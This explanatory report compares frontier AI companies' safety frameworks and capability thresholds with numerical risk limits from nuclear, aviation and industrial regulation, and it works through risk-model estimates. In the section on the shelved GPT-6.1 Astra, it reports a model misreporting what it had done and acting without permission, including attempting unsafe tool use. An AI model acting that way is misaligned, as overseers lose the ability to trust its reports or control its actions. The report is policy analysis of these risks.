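Google DeepMind's framework also recommends a level of security for each threshold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes the September 2025 version, which calls these levels "proportionate to the risks posed". Words such as "significantly", "sufficiently" and "proportionate" rest on an unstated assumption about how much risk is acceptable. A developer that would tolerate one extra attack in a century could use the same wording as one that would tolerate ten.

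Anthropic is unusually open that its own commitments fall short of what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Its policy lists both. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably, and enough security that they would be unlikely to cause catastrophe with a stolen model. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It may well do more than this minimum, but the manufacturer would be in a similar position if it published UNEP's 18% as the cut the world needs and promised 10%.

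### No common scale

OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do, while Anthropic's "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) describes a set of protections, so they are not points on the same scale. Anthropic has stopped defining these levels for future models because it found lists of required controls too rigid. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

OpenAI is moving in the same direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still writing the rules. An argument can fit a new model better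 than an old checklist can, but arguments from different companies are harder to compare. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't have thresholds for the same dangers. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic's table has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, although Anthropic deals with some other risks under separate policies. The same hacking ability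 could therefore trigger extra safeguards under OpenAI's framework but not under Anthropic's.

OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all developers would share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it.

### Knowing when a model has crossed

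Developers also struggle to tell whether a model has reached their own thresholds. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 before it had worked out whether the model required them. This was cautious, and it was possible because the protections were ready.

Automated AI research has been harder to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this, but said that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It then rewrote the threshold, which now requires either that AI could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. For example, if models would normally become nine times more powerful in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency combined, doubling the speed would fit two years'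 progress into one and make them 81 times more powerful. In July, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, though a day earlier it had said that its newest released model probably had not crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based its statement to investors on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

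METR's two findings are compatible because this threshold is an early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk is still acceptable. By the same logic, staying below the threshold doesn't prove that the risk is acceptable.

A developer can also change what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason to move to ASL-3. A year later, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had originally set, didn't need ASL-3, and made it a "checkpoint" for more testing instead. That may have been the right decision, but it meant that a model with the same abilities now needed further tests rather than stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had changed its mind about the risk.

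On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework that sets that threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, so the rewrite was not simply an attempt to make the rules cheaper to follow. Still, a company that changes a rule just as it comes into force can comply with the new version, whether that version is stricter or looser.

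### What the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra reveals

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. It was better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two ways. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

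An outsider can conclude that OpenAI has a bar and will give up a planned release to keep to it. This matters because a bar that every model passes might not restrict anyone. But the decision doesn't show how high the bar is. If OpenAI judged both models by the same standard, the bar lies somewhere between the predecessor's results and GPT-6.1 Astra's, but outsiders can't tell where without the scores.

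The bar may also have been set relative to the previous model. Suppose that model misreported its actions in 2% of tasks and the new model did so in 3%. A rule against getting worse would block the new model, but it would allow one that misreported its actions in 2% of tasks, even if 2% was already too high.

Neither problem involved a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework tracks three areas of dangerous ability, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Similarly, Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it thinks best, but doesn't list a pause among the safeguards for its four thresholds. The published thresholds are therefore a poor guide to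 when these companies will hold a model back.

### When a rival sets the bar

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds compared with a baseline, which could be a world without AI, the models available in 2023, or the company's own previous model. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. It becomes a problematic measure when the baseline is a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 referred to comparisons with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

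OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

Meta's February 2025 framework built the comparison into the threshold by counting a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would be critical, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this test.

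Suppose four developers have equally capable models, and attackers make 4,000 dangerous requests a year. Three of the developers block 99% of them, and the fourth, a newcomer, blocks 90%. The first three then relax their safeguards and block 91%, which is still more than the newcomer blocks.

| Dangerous requests that get through | Attackers divide evenly among the four models | Every attacker uses the newcomer's model |
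|---|---|---|
| Three developers block 99% | 130 | 400 |
| Three developers block 91% | 370 | 400 |

The right-hand column supports the clause because, if every attacker already uses the weakest model, stricter safeguards on other models stop nobody. Williams and colleagues doubt this assumption. Attackers may not know which model is weakest, or may find it hard to switch, and they may get more help from two models together than from either alone. Some harms also don't involve attackers. If a model gives dangerous health advice, a popular developer that relaxes its safeguards exposes more people to it, whatever the newcomer does.

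OpenAI's conditions would forbid the change in the left-hand column, where the number of successful requests almost triples. But to apply them, OpenAI would have to know which column matched its situation and how good the newcomer's safeguards were, and companies often keep details of their safeguards secret.

Mistakes about rivals can weaken safeguards even if no developer intends it. Suppose two developers each let 1% of dangerous requests through, and each promises to stay stricter than the other but overestimates the other's failure rate by a fifth. The first thinks its rival lets through 1.2%, so it relaxes to 1.1%. The second then estimates the first's rate at 1.32% and relaxes to 1.21%. If they keep taking turns like this, each believing it has kept its promise, the rate passes 2% after eight releases and reaches almost 10% after 24.

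Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but usually to stop safety from getting worse. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to allow it weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

### The case against holding back alone

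Anthropic used to have a clause like OpenAI's. In its 2026 policy, it goes further and no longer promises to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals do. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the one that paused will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence how others behave. It says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

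In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing AI development through laws that would apply to every leading developer. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The policy does commit Anthropic to hold back in some cases. If it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If it had strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models could make such an argument, it would match or exceed their safeguards. Competitors' behavior can therefore raise the standard Anthropic sets for itself as well as lower it. But both commitments depend on information about competitors that Anthropic expects it will often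 lack.

When marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its oversight trust must approve the risk report. The company must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. This is a useful safeguard because a low marginal risk can make a dangerous situation sound safe.

The argument about holding back is sound if rivals would replace whatever a careful developer withheld. But it concerns what one company can achieve, not whether the resulting risk is acceptable. In the right-hand column, 400 requests get through whether the three developers are strict or lax, and 400 may be far too many. The climate rules treat these questions separately. When the dirtier cement maker took no part, total emissions exceeded the limit, but the cleaner firm's target stayed at 42 tonnes. A competitor clause would have let the cleaner firm emit more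 because its rival had done nothing.

### Thresholds against the four requirements

Capability thresholds are not tied to a limit set outside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The companies have similar thresholds for biological weapons, which suggests that they agree to some extent on what is dangerous, but not that they agree on how much danger to accept.

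Capability thresholds also lack a common unit. A model is either above a threshold or below it, so nobody can add up the risks of two models rated High or work out how much extra filtering would offset a more dangerous ability. Emissions are measured in tonnes of CO2, so an outsider could say that the manufacturer had emitted 8,000 tonnes too many.

Capability thresholds have less need for an allocation rule than carbon budgets do. They work like a brake standard, which applies to every car without dividing a total among manufacturers. This avoids the arguments about grandfathering and growth. But thresholds don't limit the number of models, so the combined risk can rise even if every developer complies.

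The frameworks most resemble the climate system in their use of outside checks. Anthropic must get an external review if a risk report covers models past its automated research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers assess the reasoning and publish their disagreements, as METR did. But the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The policy also requires a roughly annual third-party audit, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it checks whether Anthropic followed its policy, not whether the policy is sufficient. METR, which had access to private data, could agree that the risk was "low", but Anthropic's policy doesn't state how low it had to be.

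## Could a stated limit on acceptable risk serve as the benchmark?

A risk tolerance defines how low a risk must be by limiting the probability of harm of a stated severity over a stated period. For example, a developer might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 100 people or more. A risk tolerance is the closest match to the 1.5°C limit because an outsider could compare it with an estimate of the model's risk and judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

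The limit needs all three parts. Without the probability, "100 deaths" only describes a disaster that the developer hopes to avoid. Without the period, "1 in 10,000" could mean per year or per hour, and a 1 in 10,000 chance every hour adds up to a 58% chance over a year.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer kinds of harm. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. The regulator later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which allows about the same total. If an AI developer applied the same limit to each category of risk, it could double the total risk it accepted just by splitting five categories into ten.

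### Limits for one person and limits for disasters

Regulators often set one limit on the risk to an individual and another on events that kill many people at once. Suppose 10,000 people live around a chemical works, and each has a one in a million chance per year of dying in an accident there. Accidents might kill one resident every hundred years or so, or there might be a one in a million chance each year of an explosion that kills all 10,000. Both cases average one death per century and pose the same risk to each resident. A limit on individual risk would therefore allow both or neither, although most people would find the second much more alarming.

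The table gives examples of both kinds of limit, along with limits on technical failures. The aviation and UK nuclear figures come from Koessler and colleagues. The US nuclear figures come from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a forum post that collects safety limits from many industries. The last row comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

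| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a given member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US nuclear reactors | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| US nuclear reactors | A large release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per year |
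| Major UK industrial sites | An accident that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 per year |

The US nuclear regulator also has a broader safety goal, under which a plant should add less than 0.1% to people's existing risk of early death or cancer. According to Zamalloa-Chion, the absolute figures people still cite for this goal are based on US data from the 1980s.

Aviation's limit works like an emissions intensity target because it restricts risk per flight hour rather than total risk. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year could have up to a 3 in a million chance of such a failure each year. A fleet of 10,000 of these airliners could have one about every 33 years on average. If the fleet doubled, it could have one about every 17 years, even though every aircraft would still meet the standard.

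HSE based the British figure of 50 deaths on a political judgement about one place. Parliament discussed the risk from industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, and ministers judged it to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE describes its figures as guidelines and not rigid benchmarks. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major hazard sites, describes a policy of not forcing companies to reduce purely societal risks. The framework is still in use, and in June 2025 HSE said it was moving it to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

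### Extending the line to everyone on Earth

Some people worry that advanced AI could kill everyone, and none of these limits was designed for that. One way to get a figure is to extend HSE's limit so that the tolerable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year average out at 0.01 deaths a year, so the rule becomes:

*Highest tolerable probability per year = 0.01 ÷ number of deaths*

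| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerable probability per year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion |

At the last figure, an event that killed everyone would be expected about once in 800 billion years, almost 60 times the age of the universe.

The figure of 1.25 in a trillion is an extrapolation from HSE's criteria and shouldn't be read as HSE's view of human extinction. HSE says its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also refers readers elsewhere for ways of extending its figure to other numbers of deaths, so the inverse proportion between tolerable probability and deaths is an assumption. If the tolerable probability fell with the square of the number of deaths, because people especially dread large disasters,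 the result would be 160 million times lower.

The result also depends on which existing limit is used as the starting point. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the annual probability of an event that kills 1,000 people. The UK limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000, and the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. If both limits fall in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, the limits for 8 billion deaths also differ by a factor of 100,000.

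Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, started instead from rules on radiation and calculated that, to be consistent with them, a yearly risk of destroying all life on Earth could be no higher than about 1 in a quadrillion. That is 1,250 times stricter than the extended HSE limit, even though Kent made highly risk-tolerant assumptions and placed no value on future generations. Counting the people who would never be born would make the limit stricter still.

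A much looser figure comes from the atomic bomb project. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. With today's population, that risk amounts to 24,000 expected deaths. Kent found no calculation that could have produced Compton's figure, and a colleague of Compton's thought he had made it up.

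The extension is still useful for ruling out some risks. Suppose a developer accepted a one in a million chance per year of killing everyone. Each person's own risk would be at the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. But expected deaths would be 8,000 a year, and the risk would be 80,000 times the limit given by even the lenient line from UK transport. An outsider could say that the risk was far above existing limits on disasters without deciding which limit was right. The developer's best reply would be that AI offers much larger benefits than a chemical works, so people should accept more risk from it.

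### What a limit would do for safeguards

A risk limit could show how strong a developer's safeguards need to be, which capability thresholds can't do by themselves. In the earlier example, filters blocked 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests a year, so ten got through. Suppose analysts estimate that one in 10,000 of those leads to an attack that kills 100 people or more. Ten requests then create a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack each year. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, only one request can get through, so the filters have to block 99.9%.

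Koessler and colleagues recommend using limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. A developer would choose a limit, map the ways a model could cause harm, and then work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit without stronger safeguards. They observe that companies have mostly considered whether an ability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely that is. Leaving out likelihood can make thresholds too strict, for example if an attacker would still be unable to get the materials for a weapon.

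A limit would also help a developer compare dangers. If the developer measures both biological and cyber risks in expected deaths, it can see where another million dollars of safeguards would save the most lives. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no settled method for adding up AI risks as different as economic damage, physical harm, discrimination and loss of public trust. A limit on deaths would cover only some of these risks, much as a CO2 budget leaves out methane.

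Another advantage is that people can set a limit before they know the result. Kent describes physicists who had no such limit when they assessed whether a new particle collider in New York could destroy the Earth. One group concluded from astronomical evidence that the risk over ten years was below 1 in 50 million and called this a "safe and stringent" upper bound. With 6 billion people alive, that bound still allowed for an average of up to 120 deaths. Another group said that a bound of around 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the description after Kent criticised it.

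Both groups also had strong theoretical reasons to think the disaster was impossible, so the collider may have been safe. But they decided what risk was acceptable after seeing the numbers, and Kent wanted people to agree on limits well before an experiment. A company with a finished model and a launch date would be under even more pressure to find its own numbers reassuring.

But a fixed limit moves that pressure to the estimate. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the first estimate is 1 in 5,000, the company has a reason to look for assumptions that halve the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors to judge each step of an attack. Zamalloa-Chion also doesn't want regulation to encourage "fake low probabilities".

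Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against limits is that AI risk is hard to estimate. Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its developer can't foresee or take responsibility for them all. They answer that a limit could cover only some kinds of harm, such as large disasters in which no other company is involved between the developer and the harm. People would also struggle to agree on how much risk to accept, but companies already make that choice implicitly each time they release a model.

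They conclude that risk limits should inform decisions about AI but not determine them until risk estimates improve. This is sensible if an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but it makes the limit a weaker test of whether a company's commitments are sufficient. Under their proposal, a company could release a model whose estimated risk exceeded its limit after weighing other considerations, including whether a competitor was about to release a similar model. The SBTi's validators, by contrast, have to reject a climate target that falls short of the required emissions cut.

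### Three choices behind the number

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues doubt that copying limits would work for AI, because AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Choosing a limit from scratch would involve three trade-offs.

People may reasonably accept more risk from something more useful. Maritime regulators worked out how much economic benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it would miss those such as scientific discoveries that anyone can use.

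The choice could change the limit greatly. Suppose a regulator let the tolerable number of deaths rise in proportion to the number of people who benefit. If an industrial site benefits 100,000 people and AI benefits all 8 billion, the limit on the yearly chance of AI killing everyone rises from 1.25 in a trillion to 1 in 10 million.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk and that regulators should weigh benefits only at lower levels of risk. But someone still has to decide where intolerable risk begins, and people who expect greater benefits from AI will probably set that threshold higher.

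Many regulators set the upper limit on risk without considering cost, rather than loosening it where safeguards are expensive. They consider cost only below that limit, where a company must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains how Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies this. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten. If a safety measure would prevent harm worth £1 million, the operator would normally have to take it unless it cost more than about £10 million. An AI developer under the same rule couldn't stop improving its filters as soon as it met the limit, whereas the SBTi lets a company stop at the minimum cut.

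Because risk estimates are uncertain, a cautious limit will sometimes block a safe model, and a loose one will sometimes allow a dangerous one. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, the best estimate of a model's risk is 1 in 100,000, and the top of the plausible range is 1 in 1,000. The model passes on the best estimate but fails on the top of the range. Raman and colleagues describe both tests. Choosing between them resembles choosing between carbon budgets that give a 50% or a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C, but here the two risk figures differ by a factor of 100.

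Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" limits soon, with a margin of safety. For models that anyone can download, they suggest setting some capability thresholds at about half the level of a human expert, because developers can't withdraw these models once people have copies. They also want the limits to combine the likelihood of harm with its severity, and say that industry alone should not choose them.

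Even so, the thresholds they recommend contain no probabilities. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. One example of a more precise threshold is a "z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios", but they give no value for z. They say reliable estimates don't exist yet, so they draw the line early. That may be a good reason to use capability thresholds for now, but "substantially" is as vague as the wording in the companies' own frameworks.

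### Where the analogy with planes and reactors breaks down

OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit, includes the warning "Beware the analogy". Some participants noted that AI systems keep changing, have little accident history and can do many different things, so their risks are harder to estimate than those of aircraft or reactors. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

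The reply is a good one, because an industry doesn't need a long record of disasters before it can say how many it would accept. It needs evidence later, to show that it is below the limit. When HSE wrote about the risks of nuclear power, it recalled that many experts had thought risk figures too uncertain, and too difficult for the public to understand. It decided that people ought to have an accurate account anyway.

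A more serious difference is that aviation's limit covers aircraft failures, while many of the worst fears about AI involve people who cause harm on purpose. ONR doesn't use its numerical risk framework for security decisions. It explains that an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately, and that such acts don't lend themselves to numerical estimates as many safety problems do. Unlike a faulty part, an attacker can respond to a fix, and may try a different model or a new way around the filters.

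The nuclear precedent is therefore weakest for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are prominent in AI developers' frameworks. It would also be a poor fit for an AI system that deliberately evaded its controls. It fits accidents better, such as an AI agent deleting a hospital's records by mistake. A developer could still choose a limit for attacks, because deciding how much harm to accept doesn't require a forecast. But it couldn't cite ONR as a regulator that already judges security against such a limit.

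### What the companies have stated

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on how well they define a risk tolerance. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. None documented a process for setting a tolerance, and almost none got any credit for seeking outside advice or public input.

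Most companies did better at describing what they wanted to prevent. Meta listed specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but didn't appear to connect it to particular scenarios of harm. Google DeepMind said it did not set explicit criteria for acceptable risk for its misaligned AI thresholds because they were exploratory.

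These scores cover the frameworks the companies had published before the assessment, including Anthropic's from May 2025. Anthropic's current policy still gives no probability, and OpenAI was revising its framework in August. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reported that leading companies still used capability thresholds to decide which risks to accept, and often left out safety margins.

xAI gave one of the most specific figures. Its framework refers to more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It set no tolerance for loss of control over AI. ONR also uses 100 deaths to define a major nuclear accident, but it attaches a numerical risk target to accidents of that size. If xAI borrowed HSE's line for industrial sites and extended it in inverse proportion, 100 deaths would be tolerable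 at no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. Without a probability, a developer that accepted a 1 in 100 chance every year could publish the same figure of 100 deaths.

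## Can the risk from an AI system be estimated well enough to compare with a limit?

If xAI added a probability to its figure of 100 deaths, someone would still have to estimate whether its models stayed within that limit. An auditor can read the manufacturer's gas meter, but nobody can directly measure the chance that an AI model will contribute to an attack. Analysts have to estimate that chance with a risk model, in which they split the path from an AI system to a disaster into stages and estimate each one.

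Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to a 1975 study for the US nuclear regulator. It broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each one a probability, and combined them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the idea to AI in six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, including who attacks whom and how.

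2. Split it into numbers that people can estimate: how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed at each stage, and how much harm a success does.

3. Estimate those numbers for a world without AI, mostly from past cases.

4. Choose a test that indicates how much a model could help, such as a set of hacking tasks.

5. Ask experts how far a model with a given score would change each number.

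6. Multiply the numbers together and carry the uncertainty through to the result.

### A worked example

Suppose the scenario is criminals who attack hospital computer networks. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt gets into the network | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that an intruder shuts down emergency care | 2% | 3% |
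| Deaths per shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 6 |

AI doesn't more than double any single number, but the expected deaths rise sixfold because the increases multiply. The uncertainties multiply too. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of the four numbers in the right-hand column is within a factor of three of the truth. A computer can pick a value for each from its range, multiply the four together, and repeat this thousands of times, which is called a Monte Carlo simulation. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out. With ranges that are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the result follows a simple formula:

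*Range factor for the total = (range factor for each number)^√(how many numbers there are)*

Here that is 3², or a factor of nine in either direction, so the estimate of 6 deaths a year could be anything from 0.7 to 54. If the limit were 10 deaths a year, nobody could tell whether the AI system met it.

The errors may not be independent, though. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, rarely with justification. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so an expert who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other. If all four numbers were wrong in the same direction, the range would widen to a factor of 81 either way, from 0.07 to 486 deaths. Estimating how the errors are related is possible but laborious, since a risk model with ten numbers has 45 pairs.

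### From a limit to a safeguard

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, wants developers to use risk models to turn a risk tolerance into rules for everyday decisions. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model could be, for example by its score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of attackers they stop. The risk model connects both indicators to the tolerance, so a developer who sets any two of the three can work out the third.

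In the hospital example, AI adds five expected deaths a year if every attacker can use it freely. Suppose the limit is one added death a year, and an attacker whom the safeguards stop is no more dangerous than one without AI. Then:

*Share of attackers that safeguards must stop = 1 − (limit ÷ added deaths without safeguards)*

| Model's score on hacking tasks | Added deaths per year without safeguards | Share of attackers that safeguards must stop |
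|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | None |
| 40% | 5 | 80% |
| 60% | 20 | 95% |

The capability threshold is a score of 20%, because any model that scores higher needs safeguards. A developer whose best safeguards stop 90% of attackers could release the second model but not the third. Campos and colleagues would require the developer to pause development until its safeguards were good enough. They expect developers to adjust capabilities more than safeguards, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks.

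This supplies the calculation that the companies' frameworks lack, but the result can be no more accurate than the estimate of added deaths. The second model needs safeguards that stop 98% of attackers if the figure of five is nine times too low, and no safeguards if it is nine times too high.

For now, Campos and colleagues accept a partly numerical limit, in which the developer describes the harm in words and sets a number only for its maximum probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that an AI model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

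### What experts have estimated

The most detailed attempt so far covers cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and measured harm in dollars a year. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine took part. These experts gave numbers for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, because that scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each of them.

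For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less, which may show only that one AI model can't supply five independent opinions. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems is circular.

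With the AI systems of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. It fell partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they left out the high values in the original ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Other studies estimate the risk of a deliberate or accidental epidemic. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) covers attacks by individuals or very small groups. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed it and gave their own estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills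 more than 100,000 people.

| Estimated chance per year (90% range in brackets) | Baseline | If AI gains certain dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The central estimates agree fairly well, with increases of five to seven times, though Righetti's reviewers may have anchored on the figures they were reviewing. The ranges are very wide. With AI help and no new safeguards, Righetti's estimate runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year.

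The institute's experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk, which can't be worked out from a capability threshold alone. In a scenario where AI spread dangerous laboratory skills widely, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

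A survey can reach more people if it skips the separate stages. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Earlier forecasting tournaments had produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference to how catastrophe was defined. One of those tournaments counted only events that killed 800 million people, while their survey counted a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or an equally serious harm to something like democracy. An outsider couldn't compare their percentages with a limit on deaths, because a purely financial loss would also count as a catastrophe.

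### How good the experts' guesses are

Researchers have occasionally been able to check such forecasts. In a 2025 randomised trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete basic biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results.

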